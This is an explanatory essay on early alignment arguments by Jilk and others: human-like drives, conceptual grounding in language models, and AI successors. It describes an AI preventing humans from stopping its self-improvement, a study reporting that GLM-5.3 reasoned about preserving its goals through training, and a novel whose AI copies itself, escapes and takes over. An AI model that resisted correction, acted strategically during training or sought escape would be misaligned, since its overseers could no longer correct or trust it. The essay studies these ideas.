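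Herd and colleagues therefore conclude that a human-like motivational system greatly reduces the problem of reinterpreted goals but increases the risks of drift and tampering, while fixed goals do the reverse. They had leaned towards the human-like system partly because "most humans are (arguably) benevolent enough" to use nearly unlimited power to help others. Jilk was one of the paper's four co-authors.

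### Herd's later view

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, a May 2025 post, Herd wrote that he still endorses much of the logic of the 2017 paper but not its "rather optimistic conclusions". He said he had only "semi-endorsed" them at the time, as a compromise with his co-authors.

In a comment under the post, he said he no longer thinks the framing is adequate to align AGI, even if the AGI is fairly human-like. He argued that it probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer, and that even if it does, humans are not well aligned outside their social setting, which an AGI would not share. When another reader attributed genocide and slavery to mistaken beliefs, Herd replied that psychopathy and ordinary self-interest also contribute. He said some people with normal instincts come to believe the victims are not really human, while others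 know better but go along out of fear for their families.

Reverse-engineering is a practical difficulty that research might overcome. The point about social setting is more damaging, because it would apply even to a perfect copy of a normal human brain. It also weakens the chapter's remark about benevolence, since hardly anyone has held nearly unlimited power and the record of those who came closest is not reassuring.

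Herd was giving only his own view. His mention of a compromise suggests that at least one co-author was more optimistic in 2017, but he does not say who, and his change of mind does not show what Jilk thinks now.

Herd is still open to human-like machines. He writes on his profile page that he increasingly suspects researchers should be building "parahuman" agents out of language models, partly because such agents would think in English. He would train them to follow instructions rather than rely on their having good instincts. He puts humanity's chance of long-term survival at around 50%.

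### Building in sympathy on purpose

Byrnes has spent years on the reverse-engineering that Herd considers so hard. He imagines that someone has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence, built a machine on that principle, and asked him what to do about its motives. He assumes the machine is at this point a "ruthless sociopath AI", which will lie and cheat for its reward and is indifferent to human welfare.

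He does not expect brain-like AGI to be kind by default. In his account, it learns from a reward function, whose contents its programmers can choose freely. Humans also have a reward function, made up of innate drives, and their compassion comes from a few of these drives. Engineers could copy the brain's way of learning without copying those drives, which nobody yet knows how to code.

Byrnes focuses on two of the drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant for a person to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" applies when the friend is thinking about that person, and leads people to want to be liked and eventually to take pride in their own conduct. Engineers need not copy everything, and Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

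Sympathy alone would not be enough. A powerful machine that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, much as in the chapter's example. Byrnes looks to approval to balance sympathy, since it leads people to respect what others want and follow social norms.

But approval may work only among equals. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody would detect, so the thought of being caught might never occur to it. However, he notes that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, so pride does not always depend on a real audience. He went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real. The problem is closely related to Herd's point about social setting, and the 2017 proposals for social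 drives and a good upbringing do not resolve it.

### A human standard of safety

Minai argues that people should expect AGI to be only as safe as well-behaved humans and trained animals, since humans and animals are the only general intelligences that exist. He calls this standard "bounded alignment" and defines it as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He thinks a stricter standard is impossible to meet, even in principle, because the autonomy and imagination that an agent needs to be useful also enable it to deceive and disobey.

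Like Jilk, Minai rejects perfect safety as a standard and treats drives as essential to intelligence. He is less confident, though, that people could understand such a machine by analogy with themselves. He argues that its body, senses and possible actions would differ so much from theirs that people and the machine would typically share no framework for agreeing on values, just as humans share none with other animals.

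The human standard is also less reassuring when applied to a machine than to a person. People tolerate occasional bad behaviour in each other and in their dogs because one individual can usually do only limited damage and others can step in. Minai himself expects an AGI to out-think humans and thinks it might, over a very long life, lose any good behaviour its makers gave it. If engineers ran a million copies, a fault that would be rare among people could appear in every copy at once.

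## Why a runaway superintelligence would need human-like concepts

The argument for reasoning about AGI in human terms covered only machines that imitate the brain. In a second 2017 paper, *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, Jilk argued that no AI, whatever its design, could sustain an intelligence explosion unless it could form concepts and use language much as people do. He expected such an AI to think about its situation partly as a person would, and he took "some comfort" from that.

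### What an intelligence explosion requires

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Jilk pictured it as a chain of AI systems starting with one built by humans, and called each improved version or new system a successor.

Jilk compared an intelligence explosion, a chain of AIs each more intelligent than the last, to a nuclear fission bomb. The bomb works only if enough neutrons split further atoms and the reaction gets far enough before its own energy blows the material apart. Similarly, every AI in the chain must aim to produce a more intelligent successor and be able to do it without human help. It must also be able to prevent humans or earlier AIs from stopping the work.

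Jilk's definition specifies "without human help", so it excludes a process that people keep supplying with chips and electricity, because they could stop. The process would be no less dangerous if they chose to continue.

### Seeing a bank

Jilk calls the ability he had in mind the conceptual-linguistic faculty. In his example, a person walking down a street sees a bank. The sight activates the word "building" weakly and the word "bank" more strongly. "Bank" is linked to "mortgage" and "money", which may bring up a picture of a mortgage statement, or thoughts about the legal role of money and then the word "bitcoin". Or the sight may bring back the smell of an old marble lobby, then other places where sound echoes. The person might then think that their account needs more money to cover the mortgage, and imagine logging in to the bank's website to transfer it.

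Words are discrete symbols. Jilk used the term "semantic contents" for the sights, smells and associations that go with them. These contents come in degrees, overlap, and develop through perception and movement. A concept is a word linked to such contents in both directions, so seeing a bank brings up the word, and hearing the word brings up the contents. People can use the contents to imagine the results of an action, or largely ignore them and reason with the words alone.

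Researchers call this connection between words and the world "grounding". Jilk thought earlier AI had failed because it lacked grounding. Cyc, a huge hand-built store of facts and rules, connected words only to other words. Programmers could add a detector for faces or chairs, but he thought such fixed categories don't capture how much real things vary and overlap.

### Why an AI could not do without it

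Outside people's heads, human knowledge exists mainly as words, diagrams and tools. Jilk argued that an AI unable to form human-like concepts could not use any of these effectively. Suppose it receives all the equations of physics, with a full explanation. The speed of light appears throughout, so the AI has to know what light is. Examples such as the sun, lightning and reflections would help, but it must generalise from them. It must also recognise the instruments that produce and detect light, imagine how they work, and tell a physics textbook from a poem about light. Its programmers could enter the speed of light as a fixed number, but they would then face the same difficulty with each further concept.

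Such an AI would have to rediscover much of science before it could build a successor. It would need to learn how objects move, how to make tools and how to refine minerals long before it could make a transistor, and it would not know that transistors were worth aiming for. Humans took about 100,000 years. Jilk expected a machine to be faster, but still much slower than even the "slow takeoff" other writers had imagined. He could not rule out a shortcut, though he saw no evidence for one. An AI that only rewrote its own software could avoid the problem, but he thought it would have no serious effects on the outside world.

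Jilk also argues that an AI that has to keep humans from stopping it must predict their actions, which depend on their concepts. Without similar concepts, its model of humans would be badly wrong.

Jilk claimed only that an AI needs the faculty to use what humans have recorded, not that it needs the faculty to understand the world or act in it. He allowed that the faculty might be a minor part of the machine, that the machine could ignore its conclusions, and that it need not work like a brain. A superintelligence that humans built directly, with no intelligence explosion, might not have it. The faculty alone would not be enough for an explosion, since the AI would also need some drive to create successors.

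He also admitted that "substantial functional similarity" to the human faculty is a vague standard. If it means only "whatever lets an AI use human knowledge", the claim is true by definition. The claim is empirical only if the faculty has features that researchers can check separately, such as overlapping contents learned from experience, and language models have since provided a test.

### Language models as a test

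Jilk concluded that progress towards human-like concepts in AI would be a warning that an intelligence explosion was near. He thought people might have time to intervene, because a new AI would need a period of learning to fill in its concepts. He did not trust conversation alone as a test, since engineers can build a system to pass it. He also wanted people to inspect the AI's mechanism and check whether it could apply what it read to actions in the physical world.

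In 2017 Jilk judged that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, lacked important parts of the conceptual faculty. He admired its graded, overlapping representations. But he thought its nearest equivalents to words were "impoverished" and did not affect one another, and that signals did not travel in both directions while a network was running.

The first of these criticisms no longer applies. Language models, trained largely on text, now draw on a vast range of human knowledge, write code and do research. A model's representation of "bank" depends on whether the surrounding words concern rivers or mortgages. Signals still run in one direction as the model produces each word, although it then takes its own output as input. Either this feedback is enough, or using human knowledge never required two-way signals.

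The success of these models creates a dilemma for Jilk's account of grounding. A model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything. If it has the faculty, an AI can acquire the faculty without perception or movement of its own. If it lacks the faculty, an AI can use human knowledge without it, and his argument about the speed of light fails.

He could reply that the model gets its grounding from people. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people have already connected words to things through perception, action and social practice, so a model that learns from their texts circumvents the problem without solving it. For Jilk's purposes, a model that can circumvent the problem can still read physics, though the difference may matter to philosophers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen go further, arguing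 that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without ever having met him, because they belong to a community that has long used his name, and that language models may inherit reference in the same way. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Experiments show how much a model can learn about the visible world from text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) started with a model trained only on text. For each word, they calculated the change inside the network that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find a rotation that aligns these changes with the corresponding ones in a second model, which also processes images. "Elephant" and "dog" were not among the 1,446.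 They took the difference between the text-only model's changes for those two words, rotated it and added it to the second model's processing of a photograph of a dog. The second model then reported an elephant.

The second model had learned from images paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow repeated the test on 19 image classifiers that had never seen text, and the rotated words still steered them towards the right objects. But people had sorted the classifiers' training pictures into named categories, so human concepts had shaped both sides of the comparison.

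The match is also coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) had a vision model find the ten pictures most similar to each picture in a captioned set, while a language model did the same for the captions. The two lists overlapped by 13.5% when there were 1,024 picture-caption pairs to choose from, but by only 0.8% when there were 15 million, which is still well above chance. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model may find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Stronger language models did not close the gap. These results are compatible with the elephant experiment, because telling an elephant from a dog requires only broad categories.

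Language models differ most from people where Jilk's theory would predict. They match people on the non-sensory features of concepts but lag well behind on sensation and movement, according to *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026). *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 models to repeat two experiments in which people listed the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground them. But it also found some internal features related to grounding in the models it examined more closely.

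Jilk was right that an AI needs rich, overlapping concepts to use human knowledge, but probably wrong that it must get them from its own perception and movement. He may still be right about physical work. He noted that making better chips takes practical experience with materials as well as theory, and AI models are weakest at this practical knowledge.

The faculty Jilk treated as a warning sign has partly appeared, and it has developed gradually, as he thought it probably would. He called it a sign of "imminent" superintelligence, which is more than his argument supports. The faculty is only one of the conditions for an intelligence explosion, so its arrival removes an obstacle but doesn't show how close an explosion is.

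### An AI that fears its successors

The first of Jilk's two other conclusions is that an AI with the faculty would form a concept of itself. It could form one by noticing which events it controls, or by reading what people have written about the self. He did not assume that it would be conscious. Compared with a person's idea of themselves, the AI's would probably give less weight to a body and more to its memories, purposes and connections with other AIs.

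An AI with such a concept would have reason to worry about being redesigned. Because of Rice's theorem, which Jilk had used in his 2016 paper, it has no general way to check that a new version keeps the old purposes. Even a proof about one particular version depends on a program that checks it, which could contain an error, as could whatever checks that program. Formal proof cannot verify hardware or anything learned from physical measurements. Keeping the purposes in a separate, locked module would not help either, because their effect depends on the parts of the system that perceive and measure the world.

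Jilk drew on his experience of software, where developers can make small changes for years without breaking anything, but the workarounds pile up until a complete redesign looks like less work. Neural networks have a similar problem. An engineer who suddenly adds many new units cannot know the right starting weights for them, so the network's behaviour changes unpredictably.

An AI in an intelligence explosion must therefore stop improving or accept some risk to its purposes. A successor might destroy it or use up the resources it needs, or the AI might change itself so much that nothing it recognises as itself survives. Humans face a similar danger when they build AI.

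Jilk then argued that the AI would question its values, because it would have to decide which parts of its purposes matter most before it could decide which changes to accept. He thought it could not work this out from the purposes themselves, so it would have to look beyond them. It might decide to oppose some of its basic drives for the sake of a more distant goal, as people sometimes do. That would make it very different from the machine that pursues one fixed goal without limit.

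### Choosing a successor without doubting the goal

Both conclusions depend on the absence of a guarantee, which, as with the 2016 theorem, does not show that the risk is large. For instance, a proof checker can be short, and several teams can write their own versions and run them on the same proof until the chance that all of them are wrong is tiny. Jilk's software examples are better evidence of serious risk, at least for complete redesigns, but he did not estimate its size.

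Even a large risk of losing its goal need not lead an AI to question its values. Suppose an AI cares only about planting trees and can plant a million in its current form. A modest upgrade would let it plant two million, with a 99% chance of keeping the goal. A complete redesign would let it plant ten million, but with only an 80% chance of keeping the goal. A successor that loses the goal plants nothing.

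| Choice | Chance of keeping the goal | Trees if it does | Expected trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 1 million | 1 million |
| Modest upgrade | 99% | 2 million | 1.98 million |
| Complete redesign | 80% | 10 million | 8 million |

The AI chooses the redesign and accepts a one-in-five chance that its successor won't care about trees. It would prefer the redesign to the upgrade as long as the chance of keeping the goal stayed above 19.8%. It never considers whether trees are worth planting. The 2018 chapter proposed much the same calculation as a protection against wireheading.

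Jilk's argument works better if the AI's goals are incomplete. Suppose it cares about clean rivers as well as trees, and nothing in its design settles how many trees a clean river is worth. If one successor would probably keep the goal about trees and another the goal about rivers, the AI can't rank the two successors by its present goals and has to work out what it wants. An AI whose goals consist of vague, overlapping concepts would often be in this position. But it could decide how many trees a clean river is worth without doubting either goal.

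Scrutiny by an AI would not necessarily protect people, either. Jilk listed the questions he expected it to ask, such as whether a successor would share its purposes or destroy it. These questions all concern the AI and others like it, so a machine could consider them carefully and remain indifferent to humans. If its makers had given it good values, it might lose them by questioning them. Human-like deliberation also does little to restrain AI development, since humans facing the same dilemma are building more capable AI anyway. Jilk said that his conclusions improved the odds of avoiding the worst outcomes but did not guarantee a good one.

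### A model that considers its own training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bears on what an AI might think about its successors. While reading transcripts of standard tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape later models. The tests did not mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to elicit the behaviour. In some cases the model reasoned that if it misbehaved, training might reinforce the misbehaviour. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future.

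This supports part of Jilk's prediction. A language model can consider, in ordinary human terms, how a later version might differ from it, well before it can build a successor alone. But in the examples, GLM-5.3 mostly seemed to be protecting its goals and showed little sign of doubting them. It appeared to believe that its developers shared those goals. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals preserve them by behaving well in training, so that training does not change it. Their best guess about the origin of this reasoning also differs from Jilk's account. They suspect it grew out of the model's efforts to work out how it was being tested and to earn reward during training, not out of concern for its own survival.

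### Epoch

Jilk took up some of the same questions in *Epoch*, a 406-page book in verse in which Aither, the first fully human-level AI, tells its own story. He began it at the end of 2019, before ChatGPT, and published it himself in June 2024. He told The Colorado Sun that his views on AI were "not at all mainstream", and that he chose poetry partly to make a point about uncertainty, because other writers on the subject tried to "game it all out".

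Aither grows up in a virtual world believing itself to be a human boy, according to The Bedlam Files' review of *Epoch*. After learning the truth, it receives a robot body, comes to resent its subservience to humans, and makes copies of itself to help it escape and take over. The reviewer quotes a line that resembles the problem of successors in the 2017 paper: "if the design has changed, then/who would this updated version be?"

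In the interview, Jilk gave his own view of a takeover rather than a narrator's. He thought it rather likely that humans would eventually build a system that performs all the computations of human thought and agency, and that an AI takeover would then probably not be far off. He said such systems would not need to be smarter than people, because they could back themselves up and travel over wires and radio waves. This view is gloomier than the 2017 paper's and does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

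The poem ends about two hundred years after the takeover, with humans still alive. In an excerpt with an author's note, Jilk (2024) explains that they live in primitive, pastoral and progressive societies. Arcadia, a pastoral town, forbids technical progress. Chloe, a teenager there, secretly builds a water-wheel, and Aither's machines come to take her to a city where curiosity is normal. Aither tells her that it means her no harm and that she will thrive there, but when she asks whether she has a choice, one of the machines says no.
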